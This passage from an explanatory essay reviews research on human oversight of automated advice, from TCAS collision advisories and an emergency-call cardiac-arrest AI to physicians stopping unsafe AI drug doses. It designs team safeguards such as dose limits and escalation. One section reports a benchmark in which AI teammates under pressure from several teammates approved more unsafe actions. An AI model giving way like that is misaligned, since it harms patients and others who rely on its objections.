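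The researchers scored the responses in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the advisory with the required speed. The adjusted method, which they added later, allows five seconds to react and then a realistic time to change speed. The strict figures below are from the 2020 article.

| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Adjusted, 8 seconds | Adjusted, 12 seconds |
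|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Eight seconds after the advisory, about a third of responses were classed as opposite, or flown the wrong way, under the strict method, but almost none were under the adjusted method. Suppose an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, a typical speed in these cases, gets the advisory "level off". A pilot who reacts after exactly five seconds has three seconds left to slow the climb, which reduces it by about 1,450 feet a minute. The aircraft is then still climbing at 650 feet a minute, so a textbook response can be classed as opposite under the strict method. About two-thirds of all advisories were "level off" advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski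 think the strict method probably counts too many opposite responses, though only data from the aircraft themselves could settle it. IATA now recommends the adjusted method to airlines, but they rarely share their own results, as Drozdowski and Michalski note.

However, compliance was poor by either method, and worst for advisories to climb or descend, which pilots followed correctly only about a third of the time at best. Under the adjusted method, 15 of the 22 aircraft that were flying level when told to climb had made no measurable change after eight seconds. Among the closest encounters, four crews who followed an advisory to descend passed the other aircraft with an average of 407 feet of vertical separation. Two aircraft that went the opposite way, as judged by the strict method, passed with 50 and 69 feet. Six cases are too few to measure the benefit of compliance, but the difference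 is in the expected direction.

American pilots did no better. Londner and Moss examined 80,955 encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached just 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, and 56% of pilots complied. Compliance fell to 45% on approaches to parallel runways, 29% when the advisory meant reversing a climb or descent, and 7% when both applied.

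### False alarms and safe encounters

Many of the pilots who ignored an advisory were probably in no danger. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and another 12% during parallel approaches. On a parallel approach, pilots can often see the other aircraft, and following an advisory to climb means abandoning a landing that is going well. Some aviation organisations have asked for fewer such alerts, according to Olszta and Olson, who studied 36,689 advisories to find out how many were a nuisance.

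A pilot who has had several needless advisories has some reason to expect the next one to be needless too, and it is hard to tell when one is needed. Londner and Moss applied their pilot response rates to simulated encounters with a real risk of collision. The estimated risk was higher than when they assumed the same average response in every encounter, because pilots were least likely to respond in the encounters where responding helped most. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since the response rates came mainly from safe encounters and pilots may react better when the danger is plain. Still, the results don't support the idea that pilots ignore only the advisories that are safe to ignore.

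### Why a wrong manoeuvre is not always a challenge

Radar cannot show why a crew did not follow a TCAS advisory, but pilots gave reasons in a survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*. The 3,800 pilots, from 95 countries, reported that crews had not followed 15% of advisories. In 45% of those cases, or about 7% of all advisories, the main reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft. The pilots put opposite responses, in which the crew manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory, at 6%.

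The survey's 15% looks far better than the radar results, at least partly because the radar results also count weak responses. By the adjusted method, 10% of aircraft had not responded or had gone the wrong way after eight seconds, and another 31% had responded too weakly. A pilot who climbed too gently would probably say in a survey that he had followed the advisory. The survey is therefore a better guide to how often pilots refuse, while the radar data better show how often they respond well enough.

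Some pilots have done the wrong thing while trying to comply. An older version of TCAS used the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. The wording didn't specify which way to adjust, and some pilots climbed or descended faster. The current version uses "Level off, level off" instead. The European regulator required the change to correct an "identified safety deficiency" (EASA, *CRD to NPA 2010-03*, 2010). Michalski and Drozdowski assumed that every aircraft in their data had the new version, so the old wording should explain few of their results. As another possible cause, they mention a common belief that pilots delay levelling off until they reach an altitude that controllers use.

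The Tupolev's commander, by contrast, knew what TCAS had instructed and chose to follow the controller instead. A pilot who sees the other aircraft and carries on despite an advisory has also chosen not to follow it. But neither pilot challenged the advisory in the sense of objecting openly so that others could respond. The other crew cannot tell that the pilot has declined the advisory, and the controller may not know there was one.

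These causes need different remedies, so telling every pilot to be more obedient would help only some of them. Clearer wording helps a pilot who misunderstands the instruction, and simulator practice helps one who responds slowly. A pilot who trusts his eyes more than TCAS needs a reason to change his mind, such as the risk of watching the wrong aircraft. In a few cases, TCAS gives no instruction to follow because it is in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes in this mode, and Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected it by mistake.

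### Letting the autopilot do it

Manufacturers have responded partly by automating the manoeuvre. On most aircraft, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly it, while the crew checks that the aircraft is flying the commanded vertical speed and takes over if it isn't. Another Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

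Automating the response should mainly help when pilots would otherwise respond late, too weakly or excessively. It also means that a pilot who hesitates now complies by default. But it does not settle who has authority. The Tupolev's crew switched off the part of the autopilot that controls climb and descent in order to follow the controller, and a crew determined to follow a controller today could still override the automatic manoeuvre. Crews also still need to make exceptions. If they get a terrain warning during an automatic descent, they have to intervene, perhaps after years in which the system flew every advisory correctly.

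### An AI that listened to emergency calls

In an emergency call centre, people can disregard an alert simply by not acting on it. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest quickly, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether an AI could help. Their model analysed calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a set level, the model could put an alert on the dispatcher's screen.

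The model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months and flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests. For 5,242 of these, the researchers randomly chose whether to show or hide the alert. They then excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the model had detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
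|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the model's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit, since the results are compatible with a gain in recognition of up to about 7 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, which would have required dispatchers to recognise virtually every arrest. The timing is more discouraging, because dispatchers who saw the alert took about 20 seconds after it to recognise the arrest, compared with 22 seconds for those who didn't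 see it.

Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, mostly because fewer than one call in 150 involved a cardiac arrest. The model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers needed more training and more confidence in the model, and that the model needed to give fewer false alarms. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them. Dispatchers may also have waited to confirm an alert with the caller, or already suspected a cardiac arrest when the alert appeared. They may have learned from earlier alerts to recognise arrests better without one, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

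Dispatchers also had good reason to trust their own judgement. Across both groups, they failed to recognise 54 arrests that the model had detected, but the model raised 1,519 false alerts in calls that received less than the full response for a cardiac arrest. If these two sets of calls were the ones on which dispatcher and model disagreed, the dispatcher was right roughly 97% of the time, even though the model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did.

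Whether dispatchers should have acted on the alert depends partly on how many ambulances were available. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional cardiac arrest recognised, and 2.7% more urgent ambulance dispatches overall. If ambulances are available, a 3% chance that somebody's heart has stopped may well justify sending one. If they are scarce, another patient may wait longer. An alternative might be to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally whenever an alert appears, which would take only seconds.

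In an earlier study of past calls, Blomberg and colleagues found that the model detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests, more than the dispatchers did. It performed about as well on live calls. But a study of past calls cannot show whether a dispatcher will act on an alert.

### When to comply first and ask afterwards

A pilot who spends ten seconds checking a TCAS advisory loses about 250 feet of separation and usually learns little. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights at night but could not reliably predict its movements. TCAS had measurements from both aircraft, and the BFU concluded that a pilot has no better basis for a decision. Even sincere doubt is a poor reason to delay when people have only seconds to act and their own judgment is usually less reliable than a well-tested system.

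A needless manoeuvre also usually does little harm, because a pilot who climbs 300 feet for no reason can return to the assigned altitude a minute later. A patient who gets a double dose may not recover so easily, so a hospital needs much stronger evidence before it tells staff to start the pump first and question the instruction later. The dispatchers differ from both because they can talk to the caller, which makes their disagreement with the model informative.

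Even the TCAS rule makes exceptions for specific evidence that the system lacks. Pilots may not reject an advisory because it feels wrong, but they must give priority to a stall or terrain warning. A hospital that wanted staff to follow an AI's dosing instructions in an emergency could make similar exceptions, for instance when the name or weight on the screen doesn't match the patient. The junior doctor who has read the chart would then be following the rule by stopping the pump.

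Reviewing instructions afterwards also matters more when people comply first, because nobody challenges a bad instruction at the time. After an advisory, IATA and EUROCONTROL expect the crew to file a report and the airline to compare it with the flight data. This kind of monitoring revealed that pilots were misunderstanding the advisory "adjust vertical speed". If a hospital required staff to follow an AI's doses but didn't review them afterwards, it could keep repeating the same error.

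## Teams in which an AI is one of the advisers

On the ward, the junior doctor's colleagues affect whether she challenges the AI, and the AI may affect whether she challenges her colleagues. She might find it easier to contradict the senior doctor if she could point to something on the AI's screen. The senior doctor might be harder to persuade because the AI recommended the same dose. If the AI raised an objection, the team might dismiss it because it came from a machine. Researchers cannot detect these effects by testing one person at a time, but a few experiments have added a colleague or put the AI in a team.

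### Physicians, a nurse and unsafe doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested a situation similar to the invented case. They had 38 intensive-care physicians each treat six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher.

For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's help or a second opinion. The physician then saw the AI's recommended doses and could revise their own. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This last question distinguishes physicians who simply disagreed with the advice from those who believed it would endanger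 the patient.

The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves. Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe. The unsafe ones were for far too much or far too little of one or both treatments.

| After seeing the recommendation | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted help or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Physician would stop it or wanted help | – | 92% |

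The physicians would have failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The number would have been about six if every request for help had led a senior colleague to reject the advice. Festor and colleagues think seniors would likely have done so, but they recorded only the requests, not how a senior would have responded.

Physicians wanted help in 57% of all the unsafe cases, and in about seven of the 13 where they would not have stopped the unsafe advice. These rates are similar, so the physicians probably did not sense when they were about to make a mistake. They also wanted help in about 55 of the safe cases, where asking would take a senior colleague's time and delay treatment.

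Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for more experienced physicians. The less experienced group stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations (79% against 83%), but stopped or escalated slightly more (94% against 91%). Neither difference was statistically significant. The 94% also depends on a senior colleague being free to answer, and could fall towards 79% when there are ten seconds left and nobody to ask.

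The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped were not necessarily mistakes. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient, so someone who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another reasonable dose. Stopping so much safe advice would matter more if unsafe advice were rare. In the experiment, a third of the advice was unsafe, and 59% of the stops were of unsafe advice. If only 5% of the advice were unsafe and the physicians behaved the same way, only 13% of the stops would be of unsafe advice.

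Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. But they did not look significantly more at the AI's explanation, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what had gone wrong. They could probably recognise an extreme dose without these checks. But if an AI has used an old body weight, the dose may look plausible, and physicians would have to check the chart to find the mistake.

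Physicians could also stop the AI's dose and still be influenced by it. They changed their own prescriptions after 46% of the recommendations, and the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe ones. Unsafe advice shifted the noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilo per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice, presumably because the unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had chosen. In at least one scenario, the shift was apparent only when the researchers included physicians who had asked for help, so those whom the AI influenced most tended to be those who wanted a colleague to check.

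Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision. Only two of the 38 physicians changed their minds, both juniors who switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

This does not show that physicians ignore nurses who are right. Most of the physicians had correctly stopped the advice, so they were right not to give in to the nurse. If physicians let unsafe advice through as often in these cases as in the others, the nurse had a correct objection in only about six. None of those objections succeeded, but with so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 40%. The two juniors do show that a colleague who sides with the AI can sometimes talk a less experienced doctor out of a sound objection.

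The physicians had no deadline, and the researchers allowed about seven minutes for each patient. The physicians knew that nobody had tested the AI on current patients yet, which gave them a reason to be careful. These conditions and the extreme errors probably made them more likely to stop unsafe advice than they would be on a busy ward. Nobody in the room outranked them, so the experiment does not show whether a junior doctor would stop the AI's dose after a senior doctor had approved it.

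### The AI as cover for an objection

Bienefeld and colleagues expected that people would find it easier to speak up with information from an AI, and looked for this in their study of the self-adjusting ventilator. A nurse who tells a doctor "I think you've got the wrong diagnosis" risks embarrassment if she is mistaken, whereas if she says "the ventilator shows his carbon dioxide is rising", she is only reporting a measurement, and any error would be partly the machine's.

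The 180 doctors and nurses worked in teams of four to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a heart attack, a collapsed lung or septic shock. All had at least six months' experience with the ventilator. An observer coded 9,850 events from the recordings, such as someone getting information from the ventilator or a colleague, or voicing information that contradicted what the team was saying or doing. Specialists scored each team's diagnosis and treatment, and the researchers compared the 22 teams above the median score with the other 23.

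They used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one kind of event directly follows another more or less often than chance would predict. Suppose that speaking up makes up 10% of all events. By chance, it should come next after about 10 of every 100 times someone consults the ventilator. If it comes next 20 times, a simple version of the test gives

z = (20 − 10) / √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.3

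Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

| Sequence of events | z, higher-performing teams | z, lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulting the ventilator, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

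The better teams differed in when people spoke up, which tended to be straight after someone had consulted the ventilator. They did not consult the ventilator or speak up significantly more often overall.

A significant result in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Dividing the gap between the two z-values by √2 gives a rough test of the difference, assuming that both groups produced similar numbers of events. The result is about 3.0 for speaking up and 1.0 for new hypotheses, so the difference in speaking up is probably real, but the difference in new hypotheses could easily be chance.

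Even so, checking the ventilator may not have encouraged anyone to speak. A nurse who already doubts the diagnosis may check the ventilator before she objects, and more capable staff may be better at both reading the ventilator and objecting. The negative values for consulting a colleague could arise simply because a question is usually followed by an answer rather than an objection.

The ventilator also supplied measurements rather than recommending a diagnosis or a drug, and the teams could have solved the cases without it. Using its measurements to contradict a colleague is very different from contradicting an AI's recommendation. In the invented case, the AI's dose supports the senior doctor. The junior doctor could avoid saying that the senior doctor had made a mistake by pointing to the 100 kilos on the AI's screen, but only if the screen showed the weight the AI had used.

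Bienefeld and colleagues warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing their own equally valid doubts. A junior doctor used to pointing to a number on a screen might keep quiet when she notices that a patient looks worse but no machine has detected it.

Despite these weaknesses, this study is the best evidence that an AI might affect whether people speak up in time-critical work. The staff held their real ranks and treated a life-threatening condition, though the patient was a mannequin. The evidence that people dismiss an AI's objections, or gain confidence when an AI agrees with them, comes from much calmer settings.

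### When the AI delivers the objection

Letting an AI raise an objection might be safer than citing one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in South Korea. In each of 24 groups of four, they randomly assigned three members to be seniors and one to be a junior. The groups had 20 minutes in an online chat to choose someone to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a cautious option and juniors a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus.

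Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a language model posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these messages, so they could not tell that any of the model's objections came from the junior.

| Juniors' average rating out of 7 | No AI | AI posted its own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
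|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was supposed to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe with it. The interviews suggest this was because some seniors discounted what the AI said. One said, "I just kind of ignored it", and another said its words carried less weight because it was not a person. A junior loses nothing if the seniors ignore an argument the AI came up with, but if they ignore her own argument when the AI relays it, she may conclude that nobody would listen to her either, and she can't easily defend it without revealing that it was hers.

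The relay was also slow because the AI posted only once every eight messages. One junior complained that it was hard to make a point at the right time. The groups sent roughly 60 messages in 20 minutes, so a junior who had just missed a turn would have waited nearly three minutes for the next one, and on the ward the senior doctor would have started the pump long before then.

Only 12 juniors used the relay, and they played the junior role for just an afternoon. Real juniors who could lose their jobs for disagreeing might value anonymity more. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference, but the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the AI.

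In the ventilator study, staff spoke for themselves and could use the machine as evidence, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiment the machine delivered a person's objection without showing who had made it. That may be why the machine seemed to help in the first study and did harm in the second, although the two studies differed in almost every other way too. An anonymous message on a screen is easier for a senior doctor to ignore than a colleague who says "the AI used 100 kilos and she weighs 50", because the colleague gives the doctor a person to answer and a fact to check.

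### Contrarian AI teammates

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the AI's own counterarguments did not make juniors feel significantly less safe. But Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, found that a contrarian AI made people feel less safe when they had not been told it was an AI. They had 905 people discuss a task online for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others had one or two AI members instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Participants identified only 31% of the AI teammates as AI.

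With one contrarian AI in the group, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups, and discussion quality was 0.86 lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 but made no clear difference to psychological safety.

Yet one contrarian AI also seemed to help people make better judgments on one task. People ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a crash in extreme cold, before and after a group discussion, and the researchers compared both rankings with an expert's. People in groups with two humans and one contrarian AI improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. The disagreement may not explain the whole gain, because people with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. The researchers found no such gains on an ethical dilemma or a creative writing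 task.

People gave these final rankings privately. On a ward, a better judgement helps the patient only if somebody voices it, and people are less likely to speak up when they feel unsafe. A contrarian AI could therefore improve the junior doctor's judgement of the right dose but make her less willing to share it.

The two experiments may have reached different results partly because of what people believed about the AI. Lee and colleagues labelled the AI's messages as AI-generated, and the AI acknowledged the others' view before gently raising a question. Most people in Yan and colleagues' experiment did not realise that their critic was a machine, and the contrarian AI used more negative and moralising language than human participants did. People may find criticism less threatening, but also easier to ignore, when they know it comes from a machine. Neither experiment tests this directly,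 because the two differed in tone, tasks and groups as well as labels.

An AI adviser has to raise an objection before its team can dismiss it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 19 AI models would do so in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, using tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports and clinical cases. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate repeatedly pushed for an unsafe shortcut. In other tests, a senior teammate became absorbed in a minor problem as a deadline approached, much as the crew of Kalitta 808 did when they searched for a strobe light while their airspeed fell. The same models passed 67% to 94% of these.

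The AI advisers were less reliable in larger teams, where pressure from several teammates led them to approve more unsafe actions. An AI can give way to a group too, so a hospital should not assume that it will keep objecting after three people have told it the dose is fine. The teammates in these tests were scripts and other AI models, so the results show how often an AI objects but not whether people would listen.

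### An ally for whoever it agrees with

An AI that recommends the senior doctor's preferred dose strengthens the senior doctor's position, even if that dose is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* suggests how strong this effect can be. In its quiz experiment, each team had two AI teammates. When the humans had a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, their rate of under-reliance, meaning how often they rejected a right answer from the other AI, rose to 64.5%. The AIs' confidence scores would not have helped them much, because when the humans and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was about as accurate as chance.

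Like a colleague's agreement, an AI's agreement is weak evidence if the doctor saw its answer first or if both relied on the same faulty record. One AI can also mislead several people at once, as Baker and colleagues point out, which makes a second person a weaker check. If a doctor and a nurse each catch 60% of wrong doses and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But suppose the AI's screen misleads them both in 30% of cases, and each independently catches six in seven wrong doses in the rest. Each still catches 60%, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference, but together they catch only 69%.

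Natali (2026) had people solve logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot and found that groups relied on it less than individuals did. This lower reliance could protect a team when the AI is wrong, but the team may also reject more of the AI's correct answers.

A team's ability to overrule a wrong AI may depend on what its members thought before consulting it. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 teams of students to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. Each member knew only some of the facts, and these made the best candidate look worse than the others. A team could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

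Some teams had three humans and no AI. Others had three humans and a chatbot that had all the facts and recommended the right candidate. The remaining teams had two humans and a chatbot that had only the facts a third person would have had, so it recommended a wrong candidate. Like the dosing system with an old body weight, this chatbot worked from incomplete information. The teams did not know how much information their chatbot had.

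Teams with the fully informed chatbot did better than teams without AI, but teams with the partly informed chatbot did not. Eight of the 28 teams with the partly informed chatbot chose the right candidate, compared with seven of the 25 all-human teams. In all eight, at least one person had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

Members of teams with the partly informed chatbot questioned its answers more than twice as often as members of teams with the fully informed one. They also discussed more of the facts than all-human teams did. But the questioning and extra discussion did not lead any of these teams to the right candidate unless someone already favoured that person. If the same is true in hospitals, the junior doctor's own idea of the dose is valuable partly because it gives the team an alternative to the AI's answer.

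When an AI has facts that the team needs, sharing them early helps. In Bei Yan's *It depends on the timing*, a chatbot gave teams critical information in either the first or the second half of a product-development task. The teams that got it in the first half made better decisions. This is consistent with the evidence that early recommendations can anchor people, because a fact such as a patient's current weight helps people work out a dose for themselves.

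These experiments all used quizzes, puzzles or business decisions, so they don't show how much an AI's agreement strengthens a senior doctor's position when a patient is deteriorating.

### Outvoted by AI

Two AIs can also outvote a person. In *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Hu and colleagues had people design a bridge with two AI teammates, with all three having an equal vote on each design step. People who lost a vote did not show strong negative emotions if the AIs' choice turned out to be better than their own. But changes in their self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice had been better or worse than theirs, so they may not have learned when to trust their own judgement.

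Briefly's *When AI Overrules You*, a short summary of the study, adds that the participants were 175 engineering students and that their confidence rose after poorly performing AIs outvoted them. It also describes people as emotionally neutral when outvoted, but omits the condition that the vote had turned out well. Hu and colleagues' abstract does not support that broader claim, and people might react quite differently if the AIs outvoted them and a patient came to harm.

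Voting also differs from challenging because someone who challenges a recommendation may persuade the others by giving a reason, whereas a vote counts the same whether the reason behind it is right or wrong. The junior doctor could know for certain that the weight is wrong and still be outvoted two to one.

Hu and colleagues found that even one poorly performing AI made the team significantly worse. This can happen when a team decides by majority. Suppose a doctor and two AIs vote on whether a dose is safe. The doctor is right 90% of the time, each AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right about 93% of the time, slightly more often than the doctor alone. If one of the AIs is right only half the time, the majority is right 85% of the time, and the patient would be better off if the doctor decided alone.

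Two good AIs can be just as harmful if they make the same mistakes, which might happen if both rely on the same out-of-date record. They would then always vote the same way and decide the outcome, so the team would be right only 80% of the time, however good the doctor was.

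## Designing oversight that people will use in time

A hospital can give all its staff the right to stop an AI's dose and still let most wrong doses through. The right helps only if someone notices the error, objects, and persuades whoever controls the pump before the drug starts. Take some invented numbers. Staff notice 80% of wrong doses and speak up about 60% of those. Colleagues accept 80% of these objections, and 90% of the accepted ones come in time. The share of wrong doses that the team stops is then

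0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.35

No single figure looks disastrous, yet about two-thirds of the errors get through.

| Change | Wrong doses stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Staff notice every wrong dose | 43% |
| Staff speak up about 90% of the wrong doses they notice | 52% |
| Colleagues accept every sound objection | 43% |
| Every accepted objection comes in time | 38% |

Speaking up is the weakest step, so improving it helps most, but it also leads to more needless objections. If 50 of 1,000 doses are wrong, raising the share of errors stopped from 35% to 52% stops about nine more. Suppose staff also doubt 95 of the 950 correct doses, and voice 90% of those doubts instead of 60%. They then make about 29 more needless objections. If one in ten of those overturns a correct dose, about three more patients lose the correct treatment.

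With the losses assumed earlier for the ward (100 for a wrong dose, 50 for losing a correct one and 4 for each delay), the change reduces the total loss by about 560 units per 1,000 doses. If the AI erred only 1% of the time, the same change would increase the total loss by about 100 units.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because all four figures may fall at the same time. Suppose half the errors come on calm shifts, when the figures are 0.95, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, and half on busy shifts, when they are 0.65, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.8. The averages are the same as before, but staff stop 72% of errors on calm shifts and 14% on busy ones, or 43% overall. Multiplying the averages understates this total and doesn't show how little protection patients have on a busy shift.

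Conklin, Gao and North (2026) argue in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that, for submarine crews who monitor security alerts, the manoeuvres that demand the most attention are also those during which an intruder could do the most damage. Their paper describes a design that nobody has tested, but a hospital ward's busiest shifts, when several patients are deteriorating, could easily be its most dangerous too.

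Improving one step in oversight can also weaken another. If staff start voicing weaker doubts, colleagues may listen less. If colleagues accepted 60% of sound objections rather than 80%, the team would stop 39% of errors instead of the expected 52%.

### Seconds: limits set in advance

When a decision allows only a few seconds, a person with a stop button may not be able to use it in time. At a US workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. The Copenhagen dispatchers took about 20 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest after an AI alert, and that delay would be too long for a pump that starts in ten seconds.

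The alternative is to make the decision beforehand. Many infusion pumps already have preset dose limits. A soft limit triggers a warning that staff can override, and a hard limit blocks the dose. The rule that pilots follow a TCAS advisory is also a decision made in advance.

A limit has to use information that the AI doesn't control. The AI on the ward recommended 20 micrograms a minute for a woman whose weight it had as 100 kilos, or 0.2 micrograms per kilo per minute. She weighs 50 kilos, so she would get 0.4. A limit of 0.3 would catch the error if the pump took her weight from a scale in the bed, but not if it took the weight from the same record as the AI.

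Dose limits also block good advice. Suppose an AI recommends 50 wrong doses in every 1,000, and a limit blocks 30 of them, along with 10 right doses for patients who need unusually large amounts. If a better AI recommends only 5 wrong doses in 1,000, the same limit might block 3 of them and still block 10 right ones. The hospital would therefore have to revisit the limit whenever the AI changed.

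If the pump delivers nothing after blocking a large dose, a patient who needs that dose gets no treatment while her blood pressure falls. An automatic fallback to an ordinary starting dose would give her some of the drug while someone checks the large one. The fallback still needs testing, because in some emergencies the ordinary dose is also dangerous.

### Minutes: someone with the power to stop

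A team with a few minutes to spare can use human judgement, but it needs to know whose judgement to follow. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an account by the nurse Adam Hart shows what can happen when it doesn't. An elderly woman arrived at his Nevada emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

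Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. He objected, the charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said it regards AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

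Hart noticed the problem and spoke up clearly, but his objection succeeded only because a physician happened to be within earshot. A hospital could name a doctor whom any nurse can call and who has the authority to stop the treatment. Naming one person also avoids the volunteer's dilemma. Support for this comes from theory and cases like Hart's, and no trial has compared wards with and without such a doctor.

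Second opinions have better experimental support, but they take a lot of time. In Festor and colleagues' simulated intensive-care ward, physicians wanted help in 57% of the cases with unsafe advice and 36% of those with safe advice. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would make about 28 calls about unsafe advice and 342 about safe advice. At two minutes each, the calls about safe advice would take more than 11 hours of senior doctors' time.

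Delay can also hurt patients when the AI is right. The American Medical Association article *what it takes doctors trust AI triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of patients with sepsis whom an AI had flagged. When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, doctors ordered the first antibiotic nearly two hours sooner than when staff dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never dealt with it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staff may still have responded faster to more obvious cases.

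### Longer: a judgement before the advice

If there is more time, people can reach their own judgement before they look at the AI's. This gives the team an independent opinion, but people may then reject correct advice, as many did in the trauma simulation.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a way for AI to support people's own reasoning. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with a tablet for choosing another airport when they could not reach their destination. The tablet had four versions. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second gave hints throughout the flight by highlighting possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but never recommended an airport. The third gave the hints first and recommendations in the emergency. The fourth showed the same table of airports with no AI.

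In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The AI recommended nearby Hanover, which was filling up with other diverted aircraft. The AI did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
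| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations made this mistake significantly more common than without AI. The differences between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Hints can also mislead. The tool marked a slightly wet runway at Berlin in red, and some pilots shifted towards choosing Hanover because of the colour, even though they considered the runway safe.

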